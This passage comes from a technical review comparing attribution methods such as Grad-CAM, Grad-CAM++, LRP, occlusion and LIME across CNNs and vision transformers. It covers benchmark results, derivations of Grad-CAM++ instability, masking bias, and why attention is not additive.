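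Method rankings seem to transfer better when scored with masks than with boxes. Across the six methods, the rank correlation between ResNet-50 and each of the five transformers without linear attention is between 0.82 and 0.97. With the two EfficientViTs, which use linear attention, it is about −0.1, because both CAM methods drop to the bottom of the ranking. Six methods are too few for a firm conclusion, and four of them are variants of the same input gradient.

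The ranking of methods can stay the same even when a method's quality drops sharply. The plain gradient keeps its low rank on ViT-B/16, but its relevance mass falls from 0.44 to 0.30.

Some of the changes in rank may also come from settings that suit one network better than another. *Playing the network backward*, which proposes its own attribution methods, reports a comparison in which every method with adjustable settings was tuned separately on each network, with 2,021 configurations tried in total. Among existing methods, the best at mask localisation on ViT-B/16 were LRP-γ, an LRP variant that gives extra weight to positive contributions, and AttnLRP, a version with special rules for attention, both scoring 0.644. LRP-γ also did well on ResNet-50, scoring 0.711. So a tuned method can do well on both a CNN and a ViT, which the mask scores from Nishankar and colleagues would not show because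 they don't include LRP. But the search chose settings by how well the maps matched object masks, so it rewards finding objects even more directly than an ordinary benchmark does.

Another weakness of the pointing game is that its rankings can depend on how ties between pixels are handled. In the same comparison, KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for groups of neighbouring pixels, came first on ViT-B/16 with 0.961. All pixels in a group share one score, and the software counted a hit if any pixel in the top group lay inside the mask. When the evaluators instead picked one pixel from that group at random, KernelSHAP lost its lead.

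### Faithfulness and stability scores

Finding the object is only a stand-in for correctness, so Nishankar and colleagues also tried metrics that look at the network's output. Faithfulness correlation works like the masking test by Kavak and Wachinger. It correlates the total attribution of random pixel sets $S$ with the drop in output from hiding them:

$$\mathrm{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i \in S} R_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{-S})\Big)$$

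The metric did not distinguish between the methods. Average scores ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, and a Friedman test, which checks whether methods' ranks differ consistently across networks, gave $p = 0.57$.

This is unsurprising given the settings. Each set contained 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent, so hiding it barely affects the prediction. Each image also had only 20 sets, and a correlation computed from 20 unrelated pairs of numbers varies by about $1/\sqrt{19} \approx 0.23$ from sample to sample, close to the observed variation between images of 0.22 to 0.25. Larger sets and more repetitions might give a usable signal, but the set size is the software's default, and many people will use it. A related metric, the faithfulness estimate, varied more, but its score for Grad-CAM changed from 0.229 on ResNet-50 to −0.093 on MaxViT-S.

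The pointing game did separate methods ($p = 0.00015$), but only coarsely. With eight networks, two methods' average ranks must differ by more than 5.34 places out of eleven to be significantly different in the follow-up test, so the data don't support claims about methods a few places apart. The best-placed method, SmoothGrad, ranks significantly above only the gradient and gradient×input.

Stability varied much more between networks. Max-sensitivity measures how much a heatmap changes when someone adds slight noise to the image. For Grad-CAM++ it was 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.2 on ViT-B/16. A few extreme images cause most of this gap. In a rerun on 100 images, the median was 2.0, the mean was 18.1 and the worst single image scored 523. VarGrad was similarly unstable on Swin-B, with a mean of 73.5 compared with 0.86 on PVT-v2. Stability alone is a poor reason to choose a method. Attention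 rollout, which multiplies attention matrices across layers, was the most stable method on ViT-B/16 at 0.09, but its maps were nearly flat and located the object hardly better than chance.

Plain Grad-CAM scored 1.94 on ViT-B/16 in the main experiment but 0.27 in the rerun. The evaluators attributed this sevenfold difference to the software and the choice of layer. The same problem affects every benchmark of this kind, because two laboratories that both report "Grad-CAM on a ViT" may be testing noticeably different procedures.

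The benchmark has other limits. It uses only one random seed for the methods and metrics that involve chance. The networks range from 9 to 88 million parameters, so differences between them may be due to size, and Nishankar and colleagues therefore claim only the direction of the failures. Most importantly, the localisation scores rest on the untested assumption that each network used the object itself to recognise it.

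### From photographs to medical scans

Changing the images tests a different kind of transfer. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues applied eleven methods to ResNet-50, a standard ViT and the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images, which they enlarged to 224×224 pixels. They kept only networks that classified the dataset reasonably well, and only images that the network classified correctly.

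The final score is an average rank over six metrics. Four of these restore or delete parts of the image in order of attribution. Infidelity compares the attributions with how the output changes under random noise, and sensitivity again measures how much the map changes under noise. A rank of 1 is best, and a method that always ranks in the middle gets 6.

| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CT | ViT, ImageNet | ViT, CT | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, CT |
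|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 2.67 | 7.78 | 2.17 | 4.00 | 6.17 | 4.22 |
| SmoothGrad | 4.50 | 5.78 | 4.50 | 7.33 | 2.83 | 7.56 |
| Occlusion | 4.00 | 6.67 | 6.17 | 6.67 | 5.33 | 4.44 |
| Gradient | 8.50 | 4.83 | 7.00 | 5.44 | 5.83 | 4.50 |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM is the best method on photographs, with an average rank of 2.67, and the worst on CT scans, with an average rank of 7.78. The plain gradient is second to last on photographs but ties for first on CT scans. Its average rank there is 4.83, not far from the middle value of 6, so no method did consistently well on the scans. These results are better evidence that Grad-CAM loses its advantage on CT scans than that the gradient is a good choice for them.

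Grad-CAM ranks worse on CT scans than on ImageNet in both the paper and its supplement, but the size of the decline is uncertain. The supplement gives Grad-CAM an average rank of 4.50 on ImageNet instead of 2.67, and its ranks on the three CT datasets average 8.11. The decline also appears in the insertion scores, which don't depend on how the ranks are averaged. Grad-CAM had the highest insertion score of all eleven methods on ImageNet and the lowest on two of the three CT datasets.

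The average also counts one measurement twice, because two of the six metrics have identical values in the supplement, although one is supposed to track the network's confidence as the image is restored and the other its accuracy. Occlusion's sensitivity of exactly zero on ResNet-50 is also odd. Kowsar and colleagues attribute this to the fixed sliding window, but a fixed procedure can still give different maps for different images, and occlusion scored 0.467 on the ViT.

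Across all the data, SmoothGrad ranked first on ResNet-50 and second to last on the ViT. Grad-CAM ranked first on the ViT, and occlusion ranked first on CLIP. Kowsar and colleagues find the difference between the ViT and CLIP especially informative because, by their description, both have the same backbone, a ViT with 32-pixel patches. If so, only the training could explain why the best method changed. They suggest that gradients are a poor guide to visual classes in CLIP because its training organises features around the meaning of captions, whereas occlusion doesn't need gradients.

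This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. According to the supplement's list of model files, the ImageNet ViT uses 16-pixel patches and CLIP uses 32-pixel patches. The ViT therefore divides the image into 196 patches and CLIP into 49, which could affect both coarse heatmaps and the network's response to holes. The medical results have a similar problem because those networks had different weights from the ones used on ImageNet, so Grad-CAM's lower rank on CT may be due to the scans or to the network trained on them.

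### The larger benchmark found more agreement

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced LATEC, a larger benchmark with more reassuring results. It covers 17 methods and 20 metrics on flat images, 3D medical volumes and point clouds, which are shapes represented as sets of points in space. Each kind of data comes with three datasets and three networks, for a total of 7,560 combinations. The researchers found that rankings within one kind of data typically carry over well between datasets and between networks.

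Klein and colleagues name two exceptions. The CAM methods varied more between networks. The researchers suggest this is because the last layers of different networks represent different things. LRP also ranked differently on CNNs and transformers, but it used different propagation rules on the two, so it was not quite the same method.

LATEC's result conflicts less with the 0.35 from Nishankar and colleagues than it seems to, because LATEC's image networks are two CNNs and one transformer close to the original ViT, none of which uses windowed or linear attention. Nishankar and colleagues saw the sharpest failures with linear attention, in Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Both benchmarks fit the view that most methods roughly keep their relative ranks on familiar architectures, while the CAM family doesn't.

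Changing the kind of data had a larger effect. On LATEC's faithfulness metrics, LIME had the worst average rank on images (14.7 out of 17) and the best on point clouds (5.2 out of 14). Klein and colleagues attribute this to the lower dimension of point clouds. On images, LIME's result also depends heavily on how the software groups the pixels. Grad-CAM's average rank went from 8.0 on images to 12.8 on volumes, where its maps were coarser and blockier.

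Agreement between networks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a metric that favours smooth maps, for example, will favour the same methods on every network, whether or not those methods are correct. Klein and colleagues tested whether LATEC's metrics for the same property agreed on a method's rank more closely than random ranks would. On average, the faithfulness metrics did so in only 44% of cases and the robustness metrics in 40%. Averaging over many metrics reduces the influence of any single bad one, but it can't show which of them measure faithfulness.

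The best all-round method in LATEC was Expected Gradients, also called GradientSHAP, which averages gradients over several baselines. It was unremarkable in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, with pointing scores from 0.65 to 0.92. The two benchmarks measure different things, so neither result refutes the other, but a practitioner who read only one would choose a different method depending on which one it was.

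### Ranking networks instead of methods

Some researchers use heatmaps to compare networks, but the result can depend on which heatmap method they choose. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three CNNs to classify chest X-rays and measured how much the regions highlighted in each network's heatmaps before fine-tuning overlapped with those highlighted afterward. They used 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages.

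With LayerCAM, which weights each location by its own gradient, InceptionV3 looked the most stable at 0.777, ahead of DenseNet201 at 0.699. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 led InceptionV3 by 0.690 to 0.643. ResNet50V2 came last both times, so the "complete" reversal described in the paper's main figure is only a swap of the top two. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability must be reported together with the attribution method used, which seems right even on this little evidence. Their recommendation to prefer DenseNet201 for medical use is less convincing, because two closely related methods can't establish that a network is stable under attribution methods in general, and stable maps aren't necessarily desirable. If fine-tuning made a network rely on a different part of the lung, a correct heatmap should change.

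### Networks that combine evidence differently

The same reasoning applies to a change of architecture, since a new network may use the image differently. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) found systematic differences in how transformers and CNNs use images.

They divided each image into 49 patches, blurred most of them, and searched for the smallest sets of visible patches that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence. An image can have several such sets. They then removed patches from each set one by one and counted the smaller sets that still kept at least half the confidence.

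Two imaginary networks show what the counts mean. Both see four patches and output 1 when all four are visible. Network A adds 0.25 for each visible patch. Network B outputs 1 if it sees patches 1 and 2, or patches 3 and 4, and otherwise 0. Network A has a single minimal set, all four patches, because three give only 0.75. Ten smaller sets, four triples and six pairs, keep at least half the output. Jiang and colleagues call this behaviour compositional because the network's confidence depends on many parts and falls gradually as they are removed. Network B has two minimal sets, both pairs, and when only one pair is visible, removing either patch reduces the output to 0. They call this disjunctive because any one of several small combinations is enough.

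Real networks fall between these extremes. The averages below come from 5,000 ImageNet images.

| Network | Minimal sets per image | Patches per set | Smaller sets with at least half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older training | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, newer training (C2) | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| DeiT-S, a ViT | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, trained to imitate a CNN | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
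| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| ConvNeXt-T, a CNN with transformer-inspired design | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |

The ordinary transformers are much more compositional than the ResNets. ConvNeXt has no attention but behaves similarly to the transformers, and a transformer trained to imitate a CNN behaves more like a CNN, so attention isn't the main reason. Jiang and colleagues traced most of the difference to normalisation, the step that rescales activations inside the network. In versions of ConvNeXt and Swin with smaller receptive fields, they replaced layer normalisation, which rescales across channels, with batch normalisation, which treats each channel separately. The number of smaller sets fell by about 78% in both. Sorting networks into "CNNs" and "transformers" may therefore miss the property that matters most for how they combine evidence.

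This evidence relies on hiding patches, so it shares the weaknesses of other masking tests. A network that handles blurred images well will keep its confidence on more of the smaller sets, regardless of how it combines evidence on intact photographs. When Jiang and colleagues filled the hidden patches with grey instead of blur, Swin-T's count dropped from 7,268 to 1,374, while ResNet-50's dropped from 297 to 234. Swin-T's count was still higher, but by a factor of about 6 instead of 24.

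They also checked whether networks rely on the same regions. They computed a heatmap on one network, revealed its highest-scoring pixels to a second network, and measured how much of the second network's confidence returned. A score of 1 equals the second network's average confidence on the whole images. VGG-19, an older CNN, scored 0.94 with its own heatmaps but only 0.65 with ConvNeXt-T's. ConvNeXt-T scored 0.95 with its own and 0.82 with VGG-19's. The two networks therefore seem to depend on partly different regions.

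A method can score differently on two networks that use the same patches but combine them differently. On network A, occlusion and Shapley values both give each patch 0.25. On network B, Shapley values still give each patch 0.25, but occlusion gives each patch zero, because hiding one patch leaves the other pair intact. On both networks, occlusion correctly measures the effect of hiding one patch, but a benchmark that scores how well the map locates the evidence would rank it equal to Shapley values on A and far below them on B.

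The mask scores from Nishankar and colleagues partly test which explanation fits. If EfficientViT-B2 relied on the background more than ResNet-50 does, methods in general should put less attribution on the object. Grad-CAM's relevance mass drops from 0.58 to 0.27, but VarGrad's hardly changes, from 0.58 to 0.57, and IG's peak still lands in the box on 90% of images, so the fault probably lies with Grad-CAM. The results for ViT-B/16 are harder to interpret. The gradient, gradient×input and VarGrad all lose about a third of their relevance mass on that network, while Grad-CAM's barely changes. Gradients may be less reliable there, or the network may draw on more of the scene and Grad-CAM's coarse maps may fail to show it. We can't tell which from this benchmark, because nobody established which parts of the photographs ViT-B/16 used.

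## Which assumptions of Grad-CAM and masking methods do transformers break?

When benchmark scores are ambiguous, we can use the formulas behind the methods to identify which results to distrust. Grad-CAM assumes a particular way of turning feature maps into a class score, but many transformers compute the score differently. Masking methods assume that hiding a patch removes it from the input. Reading masking scores as shares of the output also assumes that the effects of hiding different patches are additive.

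### When Grad-CAM is exact

In a CNN that averages its last feature maps and feeds the means to a linear layer, the gradient on map $k$ is $w_k/Z$ at every position, and so is Grad-CAM's weight $\alpha_k$. If the linear layer has a bias $b$, adding up the map over all positions, before the final ReLU, gives

$$\sum_{i,j}\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = f - b$$

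Each cell of the map therefore equals that position's contribution to the score. The ReLU sets negative cells to zero, so a map with negative cells no longer sums to the score. If three positions contribute 5, 2 and −3, the score is 4 but the displayed map sums to 7.

If the score isn't linear in the averaged maps, the gradient can differ between positions. Write $g_{ij}$ for the gradient on one feature map, and $\bar g$ and $\bar A$ for the averages over the grid. Then

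$$\sum_{i,j} g_{ij} A_{ij} = Z\,\bar g\,\bar A + Z\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, A)$$

The left side is gradient×input applied to the feature map, and Grad-CAM keeps only the first term on the right. The covariance it drops is zero when the gradient is constant, and large when the score is most sensitive at the positions where the feature is strongest.

Grad-CAM also assumes that each cell of the last layer represents the part of the image at the same position. If this is false, a map can divide the score exactly among the cells and still highlight the wrong part of the image.

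### Class tokens

In the original ViT, the classifier uses only the class token, so the patch tokens output by the last block have no effect on the score. Their gradient is zero, and Grad-CAM would return a blank map there. Cheng (2025), who proposes a transformer-specific method called GradToken, adds that, for the same reason, training doesn't shape these tokens. Nishankar and colleagues followed the usual practice of taking the tokens from the first normalisation layer of the last block, where the patches can still influence the class token through that block's attention.

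A small example shows what averaging the gradient does to that round. Suppose there are two patches with one feature each, $A_1 = 1$ and $A_2 = 3$, and the class token gives them attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If we hold the weights fixed, the score is 0.9·1 + 0.1·3 = 1.2, and the patches contribute 0.9 and 0.3. The gradients are 0.9 and 0.1, with an average of 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies both features by this average and assigns 0.5 to the first patch and 1.5 to the second. The attention weights have dropped out, so the patch that the class token mostly ignored now looks three times as important as the other. (In a real network the attention weights depend on the features too, which adds further terms to the gradient.)

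The map also leaves out what the class token collected in earlier blocks, which a skip connection carries past the last attention layer. The software discards the class token when it arranges the patches into a grid, so Grad-CAM can only divide among the patches what they add in the last block.

Even so, Grad-CAM's relevance mass is about the same on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50. Patch features on an object may resemble the class strongly enough to produce a peak there even with the wrong weights. The derivation therefore gives more reason to distrust the relative sizes of the scores in a ViT map than their rough location.

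### Linear attention

Grad-CAM works far worse on EfficientViT than on Swin, even though EfficientViT has no class token and its last layer is a 7×7 grid like Swin's. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the global reach of linear attention. Over 20 images, they found that the strength of the final features varied about half as much across the grid in EfficientViT as in Swin (the standard deviation divided by the mean was 0.29 versus 0.56).

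The formula for linear attention, $\varphi(Q)\,(\varphi(K)^\top V)$, suggests why. Every position multiplies its query by the same summary matrix, so positions with similar queries receive similar outputs. Softmax attention also shares keys and values across positions, but its exponential lets a position concentrate on a few tokens.

Suppose a grid has four cells, the object is in the first, and the only feature map is (4, 0, 0, 0). If the score is the average of the map, it equals 1, and Grad-CAM attributes all of it to the first cell. Adding a layer that replaces each cell's value with the mean of all four changes the map to (1, 1, 1, 1). The score is still 1, but Grad-CAM now attributes ¼ to each cell. These attributions are correct for the last layer, but three quarters of the total falls on the background.

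This would produce diffuse maps, but the maps on EfficientViT were concentrated, with peaks in corners and on the background. On a concentration index where higher means sparser, Grad-CAM scored 0.75 on EfficientViT-B2 and 0.46 on Swin-B. The final ReLU could explain the difference. Grad-CAM adds some feature maps and subtracts others, and if all of them are nearly flat, the result is too. Values of −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and 0.1 become 0, 0, 0 and 0.1 after the ReLU, and rescaling turns the last cell into a peak of full intensity. Slight noise could then move the peak, which fits the stability results, where Grad-CAM's median max-sensitivity was 0.86 on EfficientViT-B2 and 0.18 on Swin-B.

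Global reach can't be the whole explanation, because ViT-B/16 also connects every patch to every other and Grad-CAM still finds objects there. On EfficientViT, Grad-CAM reads the last feature map, so the gradient passes only through the classification layers after it and never through attention. Linear attention can therefore damage the Grad-CAM map only by changing the features. Any nonlinear step in the classification layers would be a separate problem for Grad-CAM, whatever kind of attention came before. Comparing the flatness of two networks on 20 images doesn't separate these causes. Measuring flatness in all eight networks would be an easy next step, and replacing only the attention in one of them would be a much stronger test.

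### Why Grad-CAM++ becomes unstable

Grad-CAM++ gives each location its own coefficient when it computes the weight of a feature map:

$$w_k = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g_{ij}), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{Y''}{2Y'' + Y'''\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}}$$

Here $Y$ is an increasing function of the class score, and $Y''$ and $Y'''$ are its second and third derivatives with respect to the single activation $A^k_{ij}$. Nishankar and colleagues argue that these higher derivatives cause the instability. In their account, the sum in the denominator has many terms of varying sign when attention is dense and global. These terms can cancel the second-derivative term, which leaves the denominator close to zero and amplifies noise. The researchers predict no such problem when attention is local or uses reduced keys and values.

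Their evidence is the max-sensitivity rerun on 100 images, which covered all eight networks:

| Network | Grad-CAM, median (mean) | Grad-CAM++, median (mean) | Grad-CAM++, worst image | Constant Grad-CAM++ maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 (0.32) | 0.19 (0.21) | 0.5 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.24 (0.27) | 2.03 (18.1) | 523 | 12 |
| Swin-B | 0.18 (0.20) | 0.18 (0.20) | 0.6 | 0 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.15 (0.20) | 0.15 (0.18) | 1.7 | 0 |
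| MaxViT-S | 0.25 (0.29) | 0.77 (1.53) | 11.5 | 78 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.20 (0.23) | 0.22 (0.25) | 1.7 | 0 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.89 (1.49) | 0.71 (276) | about 23,000 | 16 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.86 (1.48) | 0.84 (1.94) | 70 | 10 |

The pattern is real, but the usual software doesn't compute higher derivatives at all. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, went back through the original derivation, which sets $Y = e^f$. Differentiating this twice and three times gives

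$$Y'' = e^f\,(g^2 + f''), \qquad Y''' = e^f\,(g^3 + 3 g f'' + f''')$$

In a ReLU network the score is made of linear pieces, so $f''$ and $f'''$ are zero almost everywhere. The factor $e^f$ cancels, and only powers of the first gradient remain:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{g^2}{2g^2 + g^3 \sum A} = \frac{1}{2 + g\sum A}$$

Lerma and Lucas found the version with $g^2$ and $g^3$ in most of the implementations they examined. The torchcam library, for example, runs one backward pass and then squares and cubes the result. Another library, tf_keras_vis, explicitly takes the exponential of the class score. At least one other implementation does differentiate three times. Nishankar and colleagues used the pytorch-grad-cam library for their main results. If it follows the common formula, those results were computed without second or third derivatives. Squaring and cubing the gradient is incorrect on a transformer,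 because softmax and LayerNorm are curved and so $f''$ isn't zero.

The simplified denominator is zero when $g\sum A = -2$. In a CNN whose feature maps come out of a ReLU, all activations are zero or positive, so this can happen only where $g$ is negative. But Grad-CAM++ multiplies $\alpha$ by $\mathrm{ReLU}(g)$, which is zero there. Where $g$ is positive, the denominator is at least 2 and $\alpha$ is at most ½. In VGG16, an older CNN, Lerma and Lucas found that most coefficients were close to ½, but the extremes across 10,000 images were about −1.4 million and 559,000. They took these outliers as evidence of numerical instability. With non-negative activations, however, such outliers occur only where $g$ is negative, so they don't affect the map.

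Transformer features can be negative, which removes this protection. With a gradient of 0.1, if the activations of a feature map sum to −19.9, the denominator is 0.01 and $\alpha$ is 100. If the sum then changes by 1%, to −20.1, the denominator becomes −0.01 and $\alpha$ becomes −100.

Signed features may also explain the constant maps. Grad-CAM++ weights are normally positive, so the map can't be negative anywhere when activations are non-negative. With signed activations, the weighted sum can be negative at every position, and the final ReLU then sets the whole map to zero.

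Signed features alone don't make Grad-CAM++ unstable. Swin's final features are also signed, yet Grad-CAM++ is stable on it, probably because Swin ends with average pooling and a linear layer. In that case $g = w_k/Z$, so $g\sum A$ equals $w_k \bar A_k$, the contribution of a single feature map to the class score. With hundreds of feature maps, few will contribute close to −2.

In ViT-B/16, the gradient is spread unevenly across patches. If the class token gives a patch an attention weight of 0.1, the gradient on that patch can be about twenty times what even attention over 196 patches would give. The sum still covers all 196 patches, so the product can reach −2 much more easily. Attention may well matter, but through its effect on the size of the first gradient.

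The explanation based on higher derivatives fits the table less well. In the formula, $Y'''$ is a derivative with respect to one activation, so the sum contains no cross-derivatives between positions. PVT-v2's reduced keys and values still come from the whole image, yet Grad-CAM++ is stable on that network. On every network except ViT-B/16, the CAM methods use the last feature map. The derivatives on MaxViT and EfficientViT therefore never pass through attention, so the instability on these two networks must come from the features or the classification layers.

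On balance, the evidence suggests that signed activations bring the denominator close to zero, although nobody has recorded the denominators in these networks. Setting every $\alpha$ to ½ would test this. It turns Grad-CAM++ into Grad-CAM with only the positive gradients, which Lerma and Lucas found to be practically equivalent on VGG16. If the large jumps disappear on ViT-B/16, the division caused them. Little would be lost by making the change permanent, because the value of $g\sum A$ at which the denominator reaches zero is arbitrary. Lerma and Lucas show that $Y = e^{\lambda f}$ is equally legitimate for any positive $\lambda$, and it would move that value to $-2/\lambda$.

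### Additive scores and attention that averages

Masking methods avoid these problems because they use only the network's outputs. But LIME describes those outputs with an additive model, in which each visible part adds a fixed amount, and people often read occlusion and Shapley scores the same way. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer without position information can't be additive except in trivial cases.

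The proof uses sequences that repeat one token. Suppose the token has a value of 3. If it appears once, attention returns 3. If it appears twice, each copy receives an attention weight of ½, and attention returns ½·3 + ½·3 = 3 again. The rest of the network receives the same input in both cases, so it produces the same output. An additive model adds the token's weight once for each copy, so it can match the transformer on both sequences only if that weight is zero. The argument extends to deeper networks because the copies are still identical after each layer, and the next layer averages them again.

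The theorem compares the two models on all sequences up to some maximum length of at least two. It excludes constant functions and functions that the first token fully determines. It also assumes that the network doesn't encode positions, but nearly all practical transformers do.

A fixed start token, such as a class token, creates another gap because it lets the network distinguish different numbers of copies of a word. If the start token has value 0, the word has value 1, and all tokens receive equal attention, then one, two and three copies of the word produce 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. To become additive, the network's later layers would have to compute $x/(1-x)$, which turns these values into 1, 2 and 3. Leemann and colleagues make a similar point about positions. They say the layers after attention could in principle undo the softmax, but consider this infeasible for networks of reasonable size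 because the layers would have to do it for an enormous number of possible sequences.

Their experiments used unmodified language models with position information. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on sequences drawn from a ten-word vocabulary, where each word had a fixed weight and an additive rule determined the log odds of the label. When they repeated a single positive word, the models' outputs stayed almost constant instead of rising with each copy, and extra layers didn't help. Simple fully connected networks learned the rule well. Sequences of one repeated word must have been very rare in training, so this test partly measures extrapolation. But additive models also fitted the transformers' outputs poorly on the ordinary synthetic data.

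As an alternative, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM, which describes each token by a value $v$ and an importance $s$:

$$f(t) = \sum_i \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}\, v(t_i)$$

The value is the output a token would produce alone, and the importance determines how much that value counts relative to other tokens. Let "good" have value 4, "bad" have value −4 and "the" have value 1, and let $e^s$ be 3 for "good" and "bad" and 1 for "the". Then "the good" scores (3·4 + 1·1)/4 = 3.25. Hiding "the" raises the score to 4, so occlusion assigns the word −0.75. "The bad" scores −2.75, and hiding "the" lowers the score to −4, so occlusion assigns the word +1.25. Both numbers are correct for their own inputs, but neither is a fixed contribution of "the".

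When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from real sentences, SLALOM predicted the new outputs with up to 70% less error than the closest competitor. Its advantage mostly disappears when ranking tokens by importance. In a deletion test on movie reviews, where lower scores are better, the best SLALOM variant and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, both averaged 0.032 over the three models. LIME averaged 0.094, almost entirely because it did poorly on GPT-2. On BERT, LIME scored 0.024 and SLALOM scored 0.023.

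Shapley values and occlusion remain well defined for non-additive functions, such as the product $a \cdot b$ above, so the theorem doesn't make them wrong. It does mean we can't expect to predict the effect of removing several tokens by subtracting their scores. CNNs aren't additive in their pixels either, but a transformer of the kind in the theorem can't become additive even when the task it learns is additive. The result applies to images only by analogy, because a ViT encodes positions and normally receives the same number of patches every time.

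### The same mask on two networks

Masking also requires a way to remove a patch. A convolution needs a complete grid, so with a CNN the evaluator has to fill the removed patch with something else. A plain ViT processes a set of tokens that carry their own positions, so the evaluator can leave some out. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) compared the two approaches by removing 16×16 patches from ImageNet photographs, blacking them out for a ResNet-50 and dropping the tokens for ViT-S, a small vision transformer.

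The ResNet began to classify the mask, and its predictions drifted toward a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, that look like photographs with black squares in them. Its predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least important patches first. With a quarter of the image gone, the predicted classes were largely unrelated to the original ones. The ViT kept many of its predictions, and when it changed one, the new class was usually related to the old one.

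This directly affects LIME. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations with eight fill colours and measured how much the top-ranked patches agreed between each pair of colours. The patches agreed hardly more than random explanations would on the ResNet. They agreed completely on the ViT, but only because its patches were masked by dropping tokens, which involves no fill colour.

A more informative test removed the patches ranked highest by each of four explanations: the network's own, one from the same architecture trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On the ResNet, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate, so the test couldn't distinguish a real explanation from a random one. On the ViT, the network's own explanation changed the predictions most, followed by the one from the other seed.

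The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) concludes from this work that transformers suffer much less from missingness bias, the error caused by how an evaluator marks pixels as missing. This is true of the procedures Jain and colleagues compared, but their main comparison changes both the network and the mask. Part of the ViT's advantage comes from dropping tokens, which not every transformer allows. Windowed attention and convolutional layers need the full grid, so on Swin or MobileViT the evaluator has to paint over the patch, as with a CNN. The evaluator also has to paint over pixels on a plain ViT when the mask cuts across patch borders, as LIME's irregular regions usually do.

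Dropping a token redistributes its attention weight among the remaining tokens, because softmax weights must still sum to one. If three patches have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and we drop the first, the others rise to 0.6 and 0.4, provided the queries and keys stay the same. The change in the score then combines the loss of one patch with the greater influence of the other two. Blacking out a patch instead keeps its token, which still receives attention and may itself look like evidence for some class.

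Anyone who compares masking methods across architectures therefore has to choose what to hold constant. Painting the same pixels black gives both networks the same image, but the change may disrupt one network far more than the other. Using the removal method that best suits each network reduces this problem, but then the two networks are tested differently. Training on masked images helps with both problems. When Jain and colleagues retrained the networks with half the patches randomly removed, the ResNet's predictions became much more stable, while the ViT with dropped tokens behaved almost as before. As with ROAR, though, the explanation then describes the retrained network instead of the original.

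## Why do gradients and relevance propagation go wrong inside attention layers, and do the repairs work?

Gradient×input and LRP pass the output score backward through the network, so they need no masks and don't change the network. But they depend on the network's operations, and a transformer contains several that a ReLU network lacks.

### What happens when the input doubles

In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every input doubles the output. The product $a \cdot b$ quadruples instead. If scaling the input by any positive $c$ multiplies the output by $c^k$, a theorem of Euler's says that

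$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = k\, f(x)$$

The left side is the sum of the gradient×input scores. For the ReLU network $k = 1$, so the scores add up to the output. For the product $k = 2$, which explains the double counting in the $a \cdot b$ example.

LayerNorm has $k = 0$. It subtracts the mean of a token's features and divides by their standard deviation (the learned scale and shift that follow don't affect this result). For the input (1, 2, 6), the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 2.160, so the third output is (6 − 3)/2.160 = 1.389. The input (2, 4, 12) gives the same output because its mean and standard deviation are also doubled. Since $k = 0$, the gradient×input scores for the third output sum to zero.

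| Input value | Gradient×input | Gradient×input, standard deviation held constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.044 | −0.154 |
| 2 | −0.110 | −0.309 |
| 6 | 0.066 | 1.852 |
| Sum | 0 | 1.389 |

The gradient is correct as a rate of change. Raising the third input increases both its distance from the mean and the standard deviation, and the two effects nearly cancel. But the first column of scores is useless as a division of 1.389 among the inputs. Its largest entry in magnitude belongs to the second input, although only the third input is above the mean.

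In practice, the software adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the variance. *XAI for Transformers* proves that the share of relevance that gets through LayerNorm is then $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon + \text{variance})$, or about one millionth for a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$. Skip connections carry part of the relevance around each LayerNorm, so heatmaps don't go blank, but the relevance scores no longer have to add up to the model's output.

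Attention breaks conservation in a less predictable way. Write the output for token $j$ as $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij} x_i$, where the weights $p_{ij}$ come from a softmax over match scores $q_{ij}$ between tokens. Let $x$ be the tokens that supply the content and $x'$ the tokens that supply the queries (in self-attention they are the same tokens). If features and match scores both average zero under the attention weights, gradient×input satisfies

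$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2 \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

The last term is zero if match scores are unrelated to the tokens' features, which is unlikely because the network computes the scores from those features. The term can have either sign, so the heatmap overweights some attention heads and underweights others.
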